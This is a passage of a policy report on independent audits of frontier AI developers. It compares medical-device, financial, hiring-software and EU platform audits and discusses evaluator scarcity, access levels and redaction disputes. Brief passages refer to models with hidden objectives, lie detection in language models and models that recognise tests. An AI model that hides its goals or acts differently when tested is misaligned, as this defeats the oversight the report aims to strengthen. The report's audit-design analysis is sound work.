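A failure in the medical device industry shows what can happen when an evaluator has strong powers but does not have to use them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one in its approved design. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, 300,000 women received the implants. EU law required an outside body to certify PIP's quality system, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

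TÜV Rheinland held a position much like the one the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO. It had to meet official standards of expertise and independence, could demand whatever information it needed, and could visit without warning. Yet the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The judges held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but had to act once they saw evidence that a device might not comply with the rules.

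France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), decided that TÜV Rheinland should have seen such evidence. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted the records of its unapproved gel purchases from its database but left those for the approved gel intact, so an auditor could have found the gap. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. The court accepted that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. It sent other parts of the case, including the damages, back to an appeal court.

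TÜV Rheinland disputes this account and has said that nobody in its position could have detected the fraud. Its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* cites a January 2021 ruling by another French appeal court that the company had reacted properly to what it knew. The judgments also don't establish that it was lenient with PIP to keep a client. But a certifier that depends on manufacturers for business has little reason to choose the most intrusive check. For frontier AI, this is an argument for making some surprise checks compulsory. An auditor could, for example, compare a developer's computing logs with the safety tests it claims to have run, much as TÜV Rheinland could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its implants.

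### What financial audit changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts, also earned large consulting fees from Enron, so it risked losing both kinds of work if it disputed the accounts. In 2002 Congress responded to the Enron scandal and others with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to a company it audits. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to an audit committee of independent directors.

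The Act also created a nonprofit board, now known as the PCAOB, to oversee auditors. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects audit firms, investigates failures and imposes fines. The audited company still pays for the audit. Congress rejected a more radical change that would have made companies switch audit firms at regular intervals, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of it.

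It is hard to tell how much these reforms helped, because Congress introduced them together across a whole market. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues describe "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, which came six years after the Act. The reforms may have prevented worse failures, but there is less evidence for them than for Gujarat's package.

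Companies usually pay for the ratings of their own debt, and evidence from these ratings suggests that payment influences evaluators even in markets full of experts. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

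Frontier developers could copy the audit committee quite easily by letting the independent board committees planned under the White House accord hire and dismiss each company's outside auditor. This would keep a product manager from firing an auditor who might delay a launch. But it may work less well than in finance, where false accounts mainly hurt shareholders, whom directors are supposed to protect. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people outside the company.

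### Who could evaluate frontier AI?

Nobody has an authoritative count of qualified evaluators, partly because regulators have not settled what "qualified" means. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluators founded in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, began with eight members, all in the United States or Britain. They included METR, the research organisation RAND, SecureBio (which assesses biological risks) and Transluce (which specialises in examining what happens inside models). Apollo Research and the government institutes add a few more, but most evaluators specialise, so a developer that needs a test for biological weapons may have only two or three credible candidates.

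Philanthropy and developers fund this work, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR refuses developers' money, so it avoids the pressure over fees that Gujarat's auditors felt. It still depends on developers for access, so it would gain little from being paid from a pool but a lot from a guarantee that it could return for the next model. A commercial firm needs both pooled payment and that guarantee.

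*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

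These two complaints imply opposite biases. Someone from a movement that worries about AI catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends or a spouse connected to a developer might play one down. Neither complaint shows that METR got anything wrong, and its report on OpenAI was unflattering. But an evaluator has to convince even people who distrust it, and a family connection makes that harder even if it didn't influence the findings.

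AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to testing models. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Disclosure would be a small burden, but in a field with a few hundred specialists, a two-year waiting period would exclude many of the people who know how a frontier developer works. Banning people only from evaluating their former employers would lose less expertise.

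General audit and consulting firms could take much of the mandated work, especially the compliance audits in Illinois. Some developers already use conventional auditors to certify their information security, and large contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and miss things like how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software.

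Losing one client would harm a large firm less than losing access to one of the few frontier developers would harm a nonprofit with 20 employees. But the large firm may also want to sell the developer other services, and Short and colleagues cite research showing that auditors are more lax when such sales would be lucrative. Size did not protect Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, from that temptation. Large firms would be more credible evaluators if the law barred them from selling other services to the developers they audit.

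They would also need specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team that it audits. An accounting firm could meet this standard by subcontracting the tests to a group such as SecureBio. The accounting firm, not the developer, would then decide whether to hire SecureBio again. If the firm wanted to please the developer, it would pass that pressure on to SecureBio.

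### When evaluators are scarce

In the earlier bargaining model, an evaluator has more leverage if it is hard to replace. A shortage of evaluators should therefore strengthen the existing ones. If only two groups can competently test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one is busy, the other can insist on more time or on access to a version without safeguards.

The EU code could create such a shortage quickly. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, each model needs an outside evaluation for each of the code's four main risks, and each evaluation takes one team 20 business days. That makes 96 evaluations and 1,920 days of work, enough to keep about nine teams busy all year. Releases also cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September 2026. If all three had needed full evaluations over the same 20 days, they would have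 occupied 12 teams.

But the same shortage makes it easier for developers to use the EU code's exemption for a failed search, and it could postpone the FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement. An evaluator that demands too much may help the developer show that no suitable evaluator was available. An evaluator has the most leverage when it is hard to replace and the developer cannot lawfully go without it.

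The shortage will be worse the more thorough the evaluations have to be. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover every frontier developer at the lower levels of assurance they propose, but not immediately at the highest. Legislators under pressure to avoid delays might settle for shallow evaluations. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a surge in demand can encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work. AI agents may help, as they did when METR's team read OpenAI's transcripts, but someone still has to decide what the agents should look for.

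A regulator could reduce the harm by treating a failed search as grounds for a delay, or by offering its own evaluator. If the AI Office kept a list of teams with free capacity, a developer could no longer claim it had found nobody when a listed team was ready to start.

### Making an evaluator harder to replace

Having a regulator assign evaluators is the most direct solution and has the best evidence. Gujarat adopted this approach across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant, and industry pays a fixed fee. Random assignment would also help in the United States, where critics worry about White House influence over the government's testing centre, because an official could not steer a favoured company towards a lenient evaluator.

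Gujarat had dozens of similar audit firms, however, while frontier AI has only a handful of specialists. A workable version would draw evaluators at random from a short list for each risk and let the developer object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as poor security or a conflict of interest. The regulator would have to judge these objections itself and limit their number. Otherwise, the developer could reject candidates until it got the one it wanted.

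Fixed terms would let a developer choose its evaluator but stop it from dismissing that evaluator after a harsh report. The terms would need a minimum length as well as a maximum. Gujarat's old rules set only a three-year maximum, and auditors filed false reports because a plant could drop them after one year. A non-renewable three-year term that the developer could end early only with the regulator's consent would remove both the hope of renewal and the fear of dismissal.

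Evaluators on longer terms may grow close to the people they examine. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a developer's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short and colleagues found that returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations, which suggests that familiarity does some harm, though probably less than letting a company fire its critics. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier developer surely does. To limit familiarity, the evaluator could keep the contract but rotate its staff.

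A milder rule would let developers change evaluators but make them report it. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must publicly disclose this within four business days, along with any recent disagreements over its accounts. The auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's description. A similar rule for AI would need to cover contracts that a developer lets expire, since this is the quietest way to get rid of an evaluator. It would also need to override any confidentiality clause that would prevent the evaluator from replying honestly.

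This rule would cost little, and Illinois could add it before its first audits in 2028. A developer could still give a bland reason, such as cost. But if the developer replaced three auditors in three years and each had asked for more access, the attorney general would have a pattern to investigate.

Pooled fees would stop a developer from rewarding an evaluator for a favorable report. Brundage and colleagues list several funding sources, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence. They find insurers attractive because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. A levy would be simpler. If the developers covered by a law had combined revenues of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year, enough for 50 audits at $1 million each.

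The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a fund has to pay the real cost of a thorough evaluation, and that somebody has to check the evaluators' work. A fund that paid for every signed report would reward speed. To check the work, it could set aside a tenth of its money to have a second team repeat some of the tests, and stop assigning work to evaluators whose results the second team couldn't reproduce. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, would have to decide whether money from a levy counts as money from AI companies. If it decided that the money did count, METR would still be working unpaid.

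## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Even an evaluator that a developer cannot easily replace may see too little to judge a model, or may be unable to disclose what it finds. How much these limits matter depends on the question the evaluator has to answer and on whether readers trust its judgment when they can't check the evidence.

### Levels of access

If a model refuses to tell an evaluator how to make a nerve agent, the conclusions the evaluator can draw depend on what else the evaluator can see.

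| Level of access | What the evaluator sees | What it could learn about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's replies | The model refuses this wording of the request. |
| Probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each possible next word | Whether the model came close to answering |
| Internal activations | The numerical states inside the model as it processes the request | Whether the model seems to have recognised a test |
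| Training data | The material the developer used to train the model | Whether the model had practised on nearly identical questions |
| Internal records | Test logs, approvals, messages and interviews with staff | Whether the company's own testers got an answer, and who knew |

Researchers call access to only a model's outputs "black-box" and access to its internal states "white-box". An evaluator with one kind of access doesn't necessarily have another kind. An auditor in Illinois, for example, may read hundreds of internal documents without querying a model.

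Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which tie an auditor's access to how sure the auditor needs to be. At AAL-1, the lowest level and what they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 covers risks across the whole company, and requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

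Deeper access is not always the most useful request an evaluator can make. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit gains from access, data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe received limited information about a target model and had to answer a question whose answer the researchers already knew.

The researchers then varied the probe's access to the target model, starting with the output and moving inwards one layer at a time. They also varied the number of queries available to the probe and the probe's size, which they used as a measure of the auditor's computing power.

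| The auditor's task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to the layers nearest the input |
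| Detect whether a model's reply is a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from data and computing power |

The number of queries matters in the first task partly because of sampling error. If a classifier returns yes for about half of each group and the auditor divides *n* queries equally between the groups, the standard error of the measured gap is 1/√*n*, or 50 percentage points with four queries and 10 with a hundred.

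In the lie-detection task, the researchers also tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. More access did not always help on these lies, but more computing power did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. Suppose an auditor would be as accurate with 100 queries and no view of the model's internals as with 30 queries and a full view. A developer that wanted to protect its internals could allow the extra 70 queries instead of showing them. This could ease the shortage of evaluators, because many outside teams could do work that would otherwise need a few embedded teams.

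The trade works less well when the auditor suspects the developer of cheating. In the second task, where the developer might have swapped one answer for another, access was decisive. A legal right of access matters most here, because an honest developer would be more likely to cooperate without one. Goyal and colleagues also cite an "auditing game" in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

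A legislator can't use these results to decide how many queries or which layers to require. The classifiers in the first task had only five input features, and the largest probe in any task had 200,000 parameters, whereas a real evaluator is a team of people with software tools who may run AI agents for days. Better audit methods might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. The experiments also leave out logs, documents and staff interviews, which are most of what a compliance auditor needs, although the researchers say the method could cover them.

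### What "reasonably necessary" could mean

The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act both entitle an assessor to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for its work. That wording leaves room for dispute over how confident the assessor has to be. A signed summary might be enough if the assessor may take the company's word, but not if it has to rule out that the summary is false.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each flagship model can help with biological weapons, with safeguards off. An Illinois auditor asks for the summary of the latest test, the raw logs, the messages between the staff who ran it, and the model itself, to repeat twenty of the questions.

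The developer could hand over the summary and argue that it proves the test took place. But the auditor would have a strong claim to the logs, because without them it can't confirm which version of the model the developer tested. A claim to the messages is harder to justify, since they may contain unrelated secrets. The auditor would need them if the logs had a gap, such as missing answers to half the questions.

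Access to the model is the hardest to justify because the Illinois audit covers only compliance. Still, repeating twenty questions on the model may be the easiest way to check whether the logs are genuine. The auditor could cite the task with swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues to argue for access, while the developer could cite their finding that other resources can sometimes replace it.

If the two sides in Illinois could not agree, only the attorney general could take the developer to court. A dispute that began in spring 2028 might not reach the attorney general until the end of that year, and a judgment could take at least another year. By then the developer would probably have released several newer models. In practice, auditors and developers will probably settle what the phrase means in their first few contracts, which later auditors will copy.

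The federal bill's daily penalties would give a developer more reason to settle quickly. In the EU, the AI Office can judge whether access was "adequate", but it may learn of a problem only after the model is released. A faster system would list materials that are always necessary, such as test logs and records of model versions, and appoint a referee to rule on anything else within about ten days. It could also require the developer to justify a refusal, so that the auditor would not have to prove the value of a document it had never seen.

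### The negotiations over publication

Deep access can make publishing harder. An evaluator who has seen a company's training plans knows many more secrets than one who has only queried a public model, so the company will want a say in what the evaluator writes.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

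*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it said, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

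Anthropic's distinction between familiar and new evaluators would matter a lot under a mandate, because a mandate is supposed to bring new firms into the market and this policy would give them the least freedom to publish. Those firms would also have the weakest reputations and the most to gain from pleasing a large client. After a few years of approved reports, the temporary restriction could become routine.

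According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having company employees observe embedded evaluators. This might prevent leaks, but staff may be less candid about a safety problem if a colleague is listening. Another safeguard would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would be a reasonable precaution for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have teams inside two developers at once, and two or three biological testing groups could not keep up with half a dozen developers.

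Not every contract gives the developer a veto over publication. According to Stan, Reuters saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent.

### A verdict without most of the evidence

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions.

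Three weeks later, METR published its first large assessment of this kind, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes unusually broad access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

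They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. One of the published measurements, based on a benchmark index, gives 1.9 times. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can examine these figures, but they vary too much to settle the question.

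According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its highest-level conclusions. METR could still share the conclusions freely, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they concealed.

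The public still learned something from METR's access that it probably would not have learned otherwise. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a figure of 1.97.

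METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that could see the private report but not publish its conclusions could have shared this finding only with Anthropic.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows how access to data can help evaluators find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the models covered by the report posed very little risk of automating research, but said that the report's evidence did not establish this. METR complained, among other things, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Someone who read only a summary of the survey would probably have missed that mistake. The review did not consider whether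 Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report.

Readers must trust METR on most of the November assessment. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

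### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic says the redactions removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. Withholding it protects the company's commercial position, but may also serve safety. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. Publishing other details could help attackers, for example by showing which requests get past a model's safeguards.

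Evaluators can also be a weak point in a developer's security. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public AI models in March 2026, and in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Holding secrets from four developers makes an evaluator a more attractive target.

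Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, makes the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set standards.

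Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. A careful evaluator and one friendly to the developer can both report that a risk is low, and outsiders can't tell the two reports apart if the evidence is secret. Confidentiality is therefore more damaging when the developer picks the evaluator, because outsiders have to rely on the evaluator's reputation in place of the evidence.

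Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, partly because companies need to protect intellectual property. The disagreement is about which details deserve protection. Companies have a good case for withholding details that would mainly help a rival build a stronger model, but a weak case for withholding those that would mainly help it build a safer one. Many details would help with both. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents could help a rival catch misbehaviour, but it could also reveal how many agents the company runs and what they work on. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

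### Who decides what stays secret?

A law could require that a regulator get the full report and the public a shorter one. The FRONTIER Act does this with IVO reports, whereas Illinois lets the developer redact even the state's copy. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full version to the company's board. A regulator with both versions can see whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

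This works only if the regulator has staff who understand the report and if companies trust it to keep secrets. PBS News reports that officials at the American testing centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House, which may make companies hesitate to trust the centre. As a precaution, officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's office without taking copies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some members of an audit team. A regulator also needs the power to demand information. Anthropic refused a written request from the Commons committee, but the European Commission can demand documents under the AI Act and fine a company that gives incomplete information.

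A second approach is to let a neutral referee decide disputed redactions. The developer would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason, and the evaluator could object. The referee would read the passage in private, as a judge does with disputed documents, and allow the redaction only if the reason held up. Under New York's S10373, the verifier itself would decide, which could put it in the awkward position of ruling against a client. A referee would not risk losing a client, but would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether a detail about training would help a competitor.

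The easiest protection to provide is a right for the evaluator to state that the developer withheld something material. METR's November report shows that this can work, since every reader knows how much evidence is missing. But the protection depends on the evaluator's willingness to use the right. In its pilot with four companies, METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

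A law could remove some of this discretion by requiring a statement in every report, even if it only confirms that nothing important is missing. Evaluators would then not seem hostile for including one. The law could also bar developers from redacting the evaluator's overall conclusion, unless publishing that conclusion would help an attacker.

Even a frank statement about redactions doesn't show whether the evaluator interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. A second evaluator with the same access could check this, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. It could then publish one sentence saying whether it reached the same conclusion, which would reveal almost nothing to competitors. Developers would probably object to giving another organisation access to their secrets, so the second evaluator might have to do all its work on the developer's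 premises.

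## How mandated audits have worked in other technology laws

Technology companies already undergo outside audits under other laws, and we can compare the reports from those audits with the predictions that compliance will become a ritual. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and a settlement with the US government made Facebook pay for regular privacy assessments.

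### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit consists mainly of calculating an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer from posting a ratio of 0.7 and still using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to work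 out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked whether 391 employers had posted the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the tool's score must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this test, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides that it doesn't. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

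Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have published nothing, either because they dropped the tool or because they decided that the law did not cover it.

The state comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement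 "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

Many employers seem to have skipped the audit altogether, rather than carrying out an empty one. The audits that did take place measured how a tool treated people, though they did not always measure it well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed published audits and found problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the coverage of demographic groups. Both work for the auditing firm Eticas, which has built software to automate much of the process. A fixed calculation is easy to turn into a cheap product, and an auditor selling a cheap product has little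 reason to look for bias that the formula misses.

### What the EU's platform audits found

The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises. It cannot have sold the company, in the previous year, other services related to the subject of the audit. The European Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a redacted version.

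The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless its opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the legal text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to reply in writing. Article 37(6) lets it reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures, although *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) summarises the platform's obligation as a duty to take the necessary measures.

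The auditors have not simply approved everything. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion and only one, the pornography site Stripchat, received a fully positive one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The results for individual duties were much milder. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) calculates that negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. (KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it is partly describing its own industry's work.)

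These figures are compatible because one failed duty is usually enough for a negative overall opinion. A platform with 30 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. KPMG's percentages also leave out duties that auditors declined to judge, often because the Commission was investigating them, so the fall in negative conclusions is less encouraging than it looks.

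Auditors were much stricter about some duties than others, as the results for 2025 show.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
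| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors can take a sample of user reports and count how many people got a reply, but judging whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on elections is much harder. Auditors tended to approve that assessment while asking for better documentation. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Three auditors, for example, advised platforms to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none of them said that a particular feature should have had one.

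The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law and that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks themselves. But KPMG notes that Zalando's auditor never considered the company's internal controls sufficient to support an opinion, so it also tested the results directly. No platform's controls over its recommendation algorithms were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

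### The auditor that X replaced

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits. They and BDO, another large accounting firm, belong to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is investigating the same duty. Albert suggests that the firms fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. The consulting firm FTI did not follow this guidance when it audited the social network X in 2024. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

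X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. X has not said that it replaced FTI for being critical, but critics of letting developers choose their auditors would predict this sequence. By then X belonged to the same corporate group as xAI, so a frontier developer's group has already replaced a critical auditor with one likely to say less.

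By contrast, Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor even though FTI had rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The site again refused to introduce age checks for all its pages, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites. A strict auditor can therefore keep its client without getting it to comply.

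Firms also differed in their methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared four first-round audits of social media platforms and reported significant inconsistencies in how auditors examined the duties on recommendation algorithms. Such differences can distort the totals. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share in 2025, but its auditor judged whole articles of the Act at once, and KPMG counted each verdict once for every duty in the article.

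### Did the platform audits lead to enforcement?

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million that July. It had opened all three investigations before the first audit reports came out in late 2024, so the audits cannot have prompted them.

The audits also seem to have supplied little of the evidence. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, shows that the Commission relied on its own tests, outside studies and X's answers to its questions. The Commission found, for example, that X's public archive of advertisements made users wait 200 seconds for each report. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the same system could deliver a report in 15 seconds.

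X argued in its defence that the 2024 audit had reached a positive conclusion on the archive. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit at face value. It added that, according to the audit report, the auditors had tried and failed to reach the archive through X's programming interface, which the law requires to work. Even FTI, the strictest auditor, had apparently approved a system that failed FTI's own test. But because FTI recorded the test, the Commission could use the result against X. This is a good reason to require AI evaluators to report their tests and the results, as well as their verdict.

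Temu had not published any audit by December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* (2026) reports that test purchases found dangerous products.

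AliExpress's first auditor issued a disclaimer instead of an opinion on whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the European Commission was already investigating. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching those duties (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The audits more plausibly improved platforms' routine compliance. Between the two rounds, negative audit conclusions fell from 26% to 5% on the duty to explain why a platform had removed or restricted something, and to zero on recommendation algorithms. But they rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to notify people who report illegal content. KPMG found little evidence that the fixes in content moderation would last. New guidance or fear of the Commission could also explain some of the gains. On elections, the civil liberties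 group Liberties compared two years of platforms' risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution".

### Facebook's privacy assessments

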